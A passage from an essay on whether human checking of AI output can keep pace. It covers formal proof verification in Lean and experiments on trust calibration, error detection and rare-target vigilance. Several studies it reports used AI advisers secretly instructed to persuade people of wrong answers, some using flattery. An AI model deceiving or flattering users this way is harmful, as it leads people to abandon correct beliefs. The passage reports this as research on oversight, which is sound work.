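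Better automatic checking reduces the human effort per decision, but total effort still doubles when the number of decisions doubles. With 30% of decisions novel, one of Liang's formulas gives 0.37 units of human effort per decision with no automatic checking and 0.08 with perfect automatic checking. Perfect checking therefore reduces the effort for a task of 1,000 decisions from 370 units to 80, but a task of 2,000 decisions takes 160.

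The remaining 0.08 units, however, cover novel decisions and coordination, not checking. A program can confirm that the baker's price list adds up, but the baker still has to decide whether to sell to supermarkets or only to delicatessens. So where automatic checking is perfect, Liang's bottleneck is deciding what to ask for, and it gives no reason to think that human checking must grow.

Liang derives that human effort either grows in proportion to the task's length or stays constant, with nothing in between, because the total grows proportionally if any one component does. Liang considers this the prediction most likely to be wrong, since an agent that learned the user's wishes during a task would need fewer instructions as it went on. Proportional growth also need not overwhelm users. If effort per decision falls by three-quarters while tasks become four times as long, users do the same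 amount of work as before.

### When checking is far cheaper than producing

The best reason to doubt that checking must fall behind is that some tasks are very hard to do but very easy to check. Finding a delivery route that reaches forty shops in under 200 kilometres might take a day. Adding up the distances takes a few minutes, even if the route came from a system far cleverer than the person checking it.

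Catalini and colleagues accept this and give the example of mathematical proofs, which used to be slow to check. Mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in the 1990s. They can now write a proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why proof checking suits AI. A language model may hallucinate, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Users need to trust only the checker, a small program that experts can verify, and not the model.

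According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

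At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 60 working years to read that proof, but nobody has to read it because the program checks every step. It checks them all equally reliably, so errors don't compound and a proof with a million steps is as trustworthy as one with ten.

The machine check was also stricter than human readers had been. Most of the problems Axiom found were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were serious enough to need resolving. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for one important component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and they had to take a different route to avoid it.

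Software is closer to what most users ask of AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a desired property, and it used to be so laborious that few projects attempted it. The proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

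For work of this kind, people do not have to inspect more as AI produces more. Such work matters because much of the world's infrastructure runs on software.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof proves its formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the question people wanted answered, which is much harder in some cases than in others.

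The Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to compare with the ordinary one. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anyone who can follow that sentence and read a little Lean can compare the two, and the 13 million lines behind the result don't make this any harder.

Readers have more to check in the classification of finite simple groups. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), written years before Axiom's project, states the theorem in Lean without proving it. The statement takes only a few lines, but those lines rely on definitions of several infinite families of groups and of 26 exceptional ones. If one definition were loose enough to admit extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than the one mathematicians wanted, and Lean would still accept the proof.

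Readers also need to check what a proof assumes. Van Doorn left out the proofs by adding an axiom that lets Lean treat any statement as proved. This was an open and legitimate placeholder, but the same line hidden in a finished project would make its theorems worthless. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so this particular check is quick for people who know to make it.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake of this sort. The company was verifying the mathematics behind one of its own systems, and an error in the definitions and assumptions that the checker took as given made one theorem weaker than intended. The team saw no sign that Claude was cheating, and verification uncovered a real bug. But the staff found most of the problems only after they had built a tool to make the formal statements easier for people to audit.

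In software, people must also judge the model of the machine the program runs on. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the 123 libraries cover 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a simplified description of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the proofs address whether a program will finish normally without crashing or misusing memory. Ordinary testing can't establish that, because it tries only some of the possible inputs.

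A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. For example, a till could add the wrong rate of tax to every loaf. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specification, which means describing precisely what the software should do, and to choosing realistic assumptions. They work for a firm that sells this expertise, so they benefit if it stays scarce, but the logic is sound. Keles (2026), who is enthusiastic about formal verification, makes a similar complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean different things by "formally verified" and that systems with that label can still have bugs.

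The Anthropic project could grow so large partly because of the property it chose. Nobody wants a library to crash, so much the same requirement could serve for all 239 test programs, and people didn't have to work out what each library was for. Human effort stays low when one specification covers many outputs, but it grows when each output needs its own, as it would if the aim were to prove that each library does everything its users expect.

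### Work without a checker

Most of what people ask chatbots has no formal specification. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, makes this point about science outside mathematics, where no proof can certify that a paper's evidence supports its conclusions. Each new reader has to repeat the work of finding the main claims, tracing the evidence for each, identifying the unstated assumptions, and deciding whether the methods suited the question.

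Ma doubts that better AI will solve this by itself. Anyone who profits from plausible but empty papers can keep using a cheap, unreliable system, however good the best ones become. Ma also argues that a better generator lets one person produce many papers, while even a better checker must go through them one at a time. This second argument is less convincing, because software that can check one paper well can check thousands in parallel.

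Ma's proposed remedy is for authors to publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Authors would do this work once, and every later reader would save time. The blueprint exists only as a prototype, and it would make claims easier to inspect but would not guarantee that they are true.

Many tasks combine statements that a program can check with statements that a person must check. In the baker's report, a program can recalculate the delivery costs and the duty on each pallet. It can also confirm that every link opens and that each quoted sentence appears on the linked page, but the page may be out of date, or the rule may apply to packaged bread and not to loaves that a shop sells loose. If a program can fully check 40 of the 200 statements, the baker still has to check 160, which takes eight hours at three minutes each. A report with 400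 statements in the same proportions would take sixteen hours.

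## Experiments on whether people learn how far to trust AI

A baker who has 160 statements to check and time for only 40 needs a fair idea of how often the AI system is wrong to decide which 40 to check. Recent experiments suggest that people can learn this by using the system if someone tells them which answers were right, but may learn very little otherwise.

### Five conversations with an adviser

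The most direct test comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. The questions were tricky enough that people got only about half right.

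Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was an OpenAI model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback).

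The table shows how many people switched to the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback? | Initial confidence on fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
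| 3 (97 students) | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 US adults) | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

In the second experiment, an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. But the first two experiments took place at different times, and in both, participants felt very unsure about the fifth question, so most had little reason to resist the advice.

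The third experiment fixed both problems. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, and for the fifth question they used the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. On that question, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of people gave in to the adviser with the good record and 21% to the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a gap small enough to be chance, so the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

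With feedback, the bad adviser's success rate fell from 48% to 21%, but the good adviser's rose from 38% to 67%. That 67% of people abandoned a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. An adviser that is right four times and then wrong resembles a very accurate AI system on a small scale. People learned from feedback to trust it, which its record justified, but this made them worse at resisting its one error. Calibration helps people drop a bad system, but it doesn't help them catch a good system's rare mistakes and may make them more likely to miss them.

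In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI adviser in the first conversation adopted its answer, even though it had no track record yet. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to build up slowly, but they conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see failures.

Some participants noticed problems without acting on them. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, people who disagreed with the adviser accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones, so they partly resisted the falsehoods. Yet this didn't make them more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability,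 and 61% followed it anyway. This illustrates Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Participants also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. They thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, though it was following instructions to mislead them.

### Human advisers, and what the comparison means

The fourth experiment also used human advisers, whom Jones and colleagues recruited online and told which answer to defend. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. A good record helped the AI a lot (90% against 55% for a mixed record) but barely helped the humans (51% against 45%, a difference that could be due to chance).

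The experiment compared a fluent, well-informed AI adviser with amateur human ones, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people trust machines more than other people. Participants knew their partner only as "an advisor". Most of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly what it was, while those who talked to a human were split about evenly between guessing a human and guessing an AI. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and on nearly half of the questions they had to argue against the answer they had chosen themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, against about 5% for the AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would weigh an AI system against a professional such as their accountant.

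Human advisers were less persuasive when they argued for false answers, which helps the people they advise. They won 65% of final disagreements when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI won 78% and 63%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. If better AI argues equally well for true and false answers, users lose a clue they could otherwise use without any feedback.

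Several features of the design limit how far the results carry. The conversations were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment, and all took place in one session. The first three experiments used students at a single American university; the fourth used a broader group of adults but gave all of them feedback. Nobody earned money for being right. The models argued for whichever answer the instructions named, whereas a real system's errors are mostly unintended and might come with more hesitation. (The models did sometimes give up, in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a falsehood.)

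The design also removed a clue that people ordinarily have, which is how often an adviser disagrees with them on subjects they usually get right. Participants were wrong on exactly half of the early questions and the adviser agreed with them on exactly half, so they could not judge its quality from how often it agreed. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies, mostly of numerical or two-option advice, in which people did learn an adviser's quality without feedback. Their own result therefore shows only that learning can fail completely.

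### Pay and feedback together

In everyday use, people can also choose whether to ask AI. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 people in total, that included this choice. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

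An AI assistant based on GPT-4o was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the assistant opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure probably overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when the assistant was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so bad advice lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. This drop is a better measure of harm, but it understates the effect on people who opened the assistant because it includes those who never did. Access to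 the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though half of its answers were wrong.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested pay and feedback as a remedy. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. It also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so people became more discerning, not just more suspicious. However, the group still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

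The experiment combined pay and feedback, so it can't show which one worked. It also isn't clear that people learned anything about the assistant, because the same treatment raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on a puzzle that each participant attempted without AI. Someone who works harder on a puzzle will reject more wrong answers even if their opinion of the assistant hasn't changed.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* provides some evidence about the effect of money alone. Its participants answered questions about small visual details in films, and the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, some participants saw a reminder before each question that they would gain or lose 10 cents. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI got about 28% right.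 Money therefore made people a little more careful, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but this suggests that feedback or effort at the puzzles accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

Shaw and Nave also pool the data from all their experiments, including a small extra online sample. In the pooled data, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with the 79.8% in the first experiment because it averages over people with a time limit, people with pay and feedback, and people with neither.

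### How strongly people react to errors they see

Learning could also fail if people see the errors but react too weakly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each participant saw the tool's attempts at ten diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five were wrong, and the errors were in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

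Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and those who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure their reliance on the tool in money.

The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People did learn, but their bids fell by only six cents while the tool's value fell by 20. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds 50% of the time is worth 25 cents.

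Part of this gap could have causes other than a failure to learn. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected to do it badly. If that expectation lowered every estimate by 40%, the bids would be 27, 21 and 15 cents, and the fall from first to last would still be twice the one observed. Ten examples are also a small sample, and someone who has used AI for years shouldn't let them outweigh that experience. Either way, even with complete feedback, people adjusted only part of the way in one session.

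Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce people's reliance more than errors on hard ones, because failing at something simple looks strange. The average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, and the difference was not significant. AI systems often fail on tasks that people find easy, so users may get no extra warning from such failures. The averages don't show whether people learned which diagrams the tool got wrong, and the baker needs to know this kind of thing to choose what to check.

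### Why everyday use gives weak feedback

In all the feedback conditions described so far, a researcher knew the right answer and revealed it within minutes. Ordinary users rarely get such feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to notice errors. Advice about money, diet or careers may take years to prove good or bad, and even then other causes affect the outcome. If the baker's bread sells badly abroad, the AI's market research, the price or the bread may be to blame. Some questions, such as disputed points of history, never get a final answer.

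Without an outside source to check answers against, people learn only from the errors they catch themselves. Suppose two users each catch two errors in 100 answers. The first user's system is wrong 2.5% of the time, and the user recognises 80% of its errors. The second user is working on an unfamiliar subject with a system that is wrong 20% of the time, and recognises 10% of its errors. The two systems look equally reliable to their users, but the first user has missed about half an error on average and the second has missed 18. Experience is therefore most misleading on unfamiliar subjects, where people most need it to judge how far to trust the system.

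Learning how far to trust a system gets harder as the system improves. To be 95% confident that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, a user needs about 300 consecutive answers that they know are correct. For an error rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. A user who recognises only 40% of errors needs about 750 consecutive answers with no error noticed to establish the 1% rate, and must know the 40% figure to calculate this. The answers must also come from the same kind of task, because a good record on delivery firms is weak evidence of accuracy on labelling law.

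### Can users learn from the system's reasoning?

Many AI systems now show written reasoning with their answers, which might let users find errors without waiting for the outcome. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI's verdict and the reasoning behind it. In some cases the researchers had left out an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

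Participants flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that had no error, so some of the 39.4% must be false alarms or lucky guesses. It makes sense that omissions were harder to catch, since a contradiction is visible on the page, but readers can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there. In the baker's report, a sentence saying that sesame both does and doesn't need a warning would stand out, but a failure to mention allergens wouldn't. Unfortunately, omissions were also the most common error in the natural reasoning of the six AI models that Park and colleagues examined.

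Confident wording made people less likely to flag errors. Trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with its verdict (0.82), and people who agreed with the verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error in the reasoning. A user who judges the system by whether they agree with it learns how often its verdicts match their own opinions, which is a useful guide to its accuracy only if those opinions are usually right.

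Each person saw one example, so this experiment measures detection, not learning. Asking about errors may also have made people look harder than they would in everyday use. On the other hand, moral scenarios are an unusually difficult test because people already disagree about the right verdict.

### Can checking teach people to trust?

People may learn from the errors they catch, but Rowe's essay *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* argues that telling them to check everything will make them less cautious. The essay is about teaching and has no data of its own.

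Students who check a poor system soon find mistakes and learn that it is fallible. As systems improve, the remaining errors are rarer and more plausible, so students check repeatedly and find nothing. Each check that finds nothing makes the system look safer, even when the student has missed an error. Checking also takes effort and brings no visible reward. Rowe compares this to what psychologists call extinction, in which a habit fades because it no longer brings a reward.

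The argument treats two different cases as one. If the system is good and the check would have found an error, the student is right to trust the system more. But students will trust it too much when their check catches fewer errors than they think. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the student's check catches 30% of errors. If the check finds nothing, the chance of error falls only to about 7%, but a student who believes the check catches 90% of errors will think it has fallen to about 1%.

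Jones and colleagues' experiments fit part of Rowe's prediction. In their second experiment, people who got no feedback didn't become more trusting from one conversation to the next, so repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough to raise trust. But a student who keeps checking the AI and finding it right resembles the group that saw a good adviser confirmed four times, and 67% of that group then accepted a false answer. Jones and colleagues didn't test whether the habit of checking also fades over a school year.

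Rowe still wants schools to teach verification, and recommends teaching students which claims they can check independently and having them practise where checking is worthwhile. Seeded errors would be one way to arrange this in a classroom, where a teacher knows the answers and the errors wouldn't harm customers.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) formally models a related problem it calls the accuracy paradox. An assistant that is always right may teach people less about judging for themselves than one known to err, because it gives them fewer reasons to check. In the model, people learn the same amount from a genuine check, whatever prompted it. Rowe is concerned with people's willingness to check, while the model describes what they gain by checking, so both could be right. The model's predictions still need testing on people.

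### Supervisors who never find out

Weak feedback can also keep people too distrustful. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person supervising a machine in repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor is rational and updates their beliefs correctly, but tries to make the best choice in each case rather than test the machine.

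In the model, as *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes it, the supervisor sees how good a recommendation was only after choosing to act. Suppose the machine recommends biopsies for ten patients, eight of whom have tumours, and the doctor, who thinks all ten are healthy, overrules it each time. Without biopsy results, the doctor doesn't learn that the machine was right about eight of them, and doubts its next recommendation just as much. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that in some situations the supervisor never learns how good the machine is and indefinitely keeps overruling it some of the time.

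ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* concludes that people who often overrule a machine aren't necessarily prejudiced against machines. The nature of their work can keep them from learning how far to trust the machine. They could occasionally follow its advice just to see what happens, but a doctor can't easily justify an operation for that reason.

The same gap could also let misplaced trust persist, though that goes beyond the summaries of the model given here. If an AI system tells the baker that a foreign market isn't worth entering and the baker stays out, the baker will have no sales figures to show whether the advice was wrong. How serious this is depends on how much people can still learn when they don't act. The baker has no customers in that market to follow up, but many missed tumours show up later, so a hospital that follows its patients can recover some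 of the lost feedback.

People can sometimes judge when to trust a system without feedback if they have other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For a time, the screen sometimes showed a miscalculated score. Staff, who had details of the case to compare it with, overrode the score more often when it was badly wrong, even though overriding many high scores required a supervisor's approval. The result is encouraging for work where people have their own evidence, but less so for a baker whose only source on foreign law is the system itself.

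### From one session to months of use

People in these experiments learned to doubt an adviser that was wrong half the time or more, provided they were told which answers were wrong. This is somewhat reassuring about unreliable products but is weak evidence about reliable ones, because the lowest steady error rate in any of these learning experiments was 10%. At an error rate of 1%, most participants in a session of five, seven or ten tasks would see no errors, so a short experiment can hardly test whether they would learn.

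Months of use could help people learn how far to trust an AI, because slow feedback has time to arrive and people who return to the same task may discover where the AI tends to get it wrong. Long use could also make their judgment worse if many good answers in a row lead them to stop checking, or if they grow attached to a system that flatters them. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with persuasion, but they didn't vary it at random, so they can't say that it caused people to give in.

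Long experience also loses value when the system changes. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during Jones and colleagues' project, so the last experiment used GPT-5. On comparable questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. It also never abandoned a false position, whereas GPT-4.5 had done so in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend one. A user who had learned to watch for the model backing down would have lost that clue with the update. To find out whether users' learning keeps up, researchers would need to follow the same people through such changes for months, with an independent record of which answers were wrong.

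## Experiments on finding errors when errors are rare

A user who knows how far to trust an AI system still has to notice its wrong answers. Psychologists have studied tasks like this since the Second World War, mostly with radar screens, X-rays and airport baggage. They have found that attention fades during a long watch and, separately, that even fresh observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

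### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals as the hours passed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth published the first results in 1948. In the best-known test, people watched a clock hand for an occasional step of twice the usual length. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later studies found that at least half of the total decline came within the first 15 minutes.

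The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The standing notice that AI can make mistakes is also a form of urging, so it may not work either.

The baker can manage fading attention by spreading ten hours of checking over a week and taking breaks. The problem is more serious for someone who has to watch an AI agent work in real time, because the agent sets the pace.

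### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in displays somewhat like those baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people, who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The ten who worked under the usual rules missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays had one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did, although the researchers had warned them not to answer "absent" automatically.

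The other ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but with ten people the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Slow, expert readers also seem to miss more when targets are rare, which hurried key presses would not explain. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists who read mammograms. According to HealthManagement's summary, they missed 30% of cancers when the images were part of their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology experiment from 2003 that found no significant effect,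 and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

The rarity of a particular kind of target seems to matter too. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed a very large number of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of the gap may be because players had less practice at recognising the rarest items. For the baker, wrong delivery prices might be fairly common, while an invented exemption from allergen law turns up once in a thousand statements. Catching the wrong prices would then be poor evidence that the baker could catch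 the invented exemption.

### Why a good judge misses more

Signal detection theory explains how people can miss more targets without getting worse at telling them apart from everything else. Suppose wrong statements in the baker's report look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but some wrong ones look fine and some correct ones look odd. The baker flags every statement that looks suspicious enough, and the level required is called the decision criterion.

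Flagging a wrong statement is a hit, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. The hit rate is therefore the detection rate. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the baker can tell wrong statements from correct ones. It is the difference between the baker's average suspicion of wrong statements and of correct ones, in standard deviations.

In the table, d′ is always 2, and the checker chooses the criterion that leads to the fewest mistakes, counting misses and false alarms equally. The criterion is measured in standard deviations above the average for correct statements.

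| Share of statements wrong | Criterion | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Missed errors per 10,000 statements | False alarms per 10,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 793 | 793 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% | 539 | 161 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 90 | 5 |

As errors become rarer, the checker requires stronger evidence because most statements that look moderately suspicious are correct. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, uncaught errors fall only by a factor of six.

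The earlier examples kept the detection rate fixed at 80%, but here it falls along with the error rate, so the value of checking falls much faster. If each error costs the baker $500, a check is worth about $23 at an error rate of 10% and about 49 cents at 1%.

However, a checker who fears misses more than false alarms can choose a looser criterion. With the criterion back at 1.0, the checker would catch 84 of the 100 errors in the bottom row but would also raise about 1,570 false alarms. That could be reasonable if clearing up a false alarm takes ten seconds, but not if it takes a call to a lawyer.

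Fleck and Mitroff's results fit this account well. As tools became rarer, the people without a correction key found fewer, but their false alarms also fell, from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06%. Together, the hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of rarity. The calculation is rough, since it uses group averages and the 0.06% rate represents only about six false alarms, but it shows no sign that people became worse at recognising tools.

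The decline over a long watch may partly have the same cause. The National Academies' chapter concludes that the decline often reflects a stricter criterion, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. Researchers still disagree. Some experiments in the 1960s found that sensitivity fell as well. The 2025 review points out that people may also look away or daydream, which likewise produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

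### Making errors seem more common

If rarity makes people too strict, an organisation could try to make errors seem less rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants judged whether a white blood cell was cancerous.

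Epping and colleagues gave participants feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. The other two-thirds were the real work and came without feedback. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the real-work images in every group, but in either 20% or 50% of the feedback images, depending on the group. Some participants were asked for a yes or no and others for a probability.

When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individual participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the real work. Participants who saw 50% cancerous images in feedback missed fewer but raised more false alarms, as expected if they used a looser criterion for calling a cell cancerous.

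The experiment can't show which part of the change worked. Only the feedback images counted towards the prizes, so a competitor in the balanced group had good reason to judge every image as if half were cancerous. The balanced mix also raised the share of cancerous cells participants saw overall from 20% to 30%. An employer may not care about the cause, but 20% is far from rare, and the method may not work as well at 1%.

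Asking more people helps less than one might hope, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss the errors. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the average student missed 51.1% of those. A majority vote missed slightly more, because voting amplifies whatever most people think.

In the field experiment, combining nine yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of the cancerous cells in the group whose feedback matched the real work. Probabilities were more useful. Epping and colleagues first used the known images to correct each participant's probabilities, then averaged nine of them per image. The averages were still far too low. For example, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Correcting the averages as well cut misses to about 9%, with only 3% false alarms. The participants'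 answers had contained enough information to find most of the cancerous cells, but a 50% cut-off discarded it. A private user does not have nine colleagues or a set of known answers to make this correction.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. The researchers instead scattered known targets through the task. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the real displays contained one. Mixing 50 known targets into 250 real displays helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

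In a second experiment, participants looked for both T and O, and the benefit was mainly in finding whichever letter appeared more often among the known targets. Eye tracking showed that people were drawn towards shapes that resembled the known targets, but didn't inspect more of the display. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback alone.

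Seeded errors, which appeared earlier as a way to pay reviewers for effort, may also change what reviewers look for. If an employer plants mostly wrong numbers, reviewers may get better at finding wrong numbers but no better at noticing other errors, such as a missing allergen warning. Airports already do something similar. Many countries require software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, though airports use it mainly to train and monitor screeners. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people read each image.

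### People reviewing an AI's suggestions

People may also miss errors because they stop trying. For the working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés in a preregistered experiment and gave AI recommendations to a random subset of the recruiters. As described earlier, those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and made worse assessments than those with the weaker one. According to Big Think, recruiters with the weaker AI improved over time, both in their own skills and in how they used the AI, while those with the better AI did not.

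Skimming is harder to correct than a strict criterion for flagging errors. A reviewer who has read the résumé but flags only the errors they are sure of can catch more straight away by becoming more suspicious. Extra suspicion would mostly produce false alarms if the reviewer had only skimmed it, because they would have little to base a judgement on.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026) studied a task much closer to checking a research report. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the wrong figures themselves to imitate common errors by language models.

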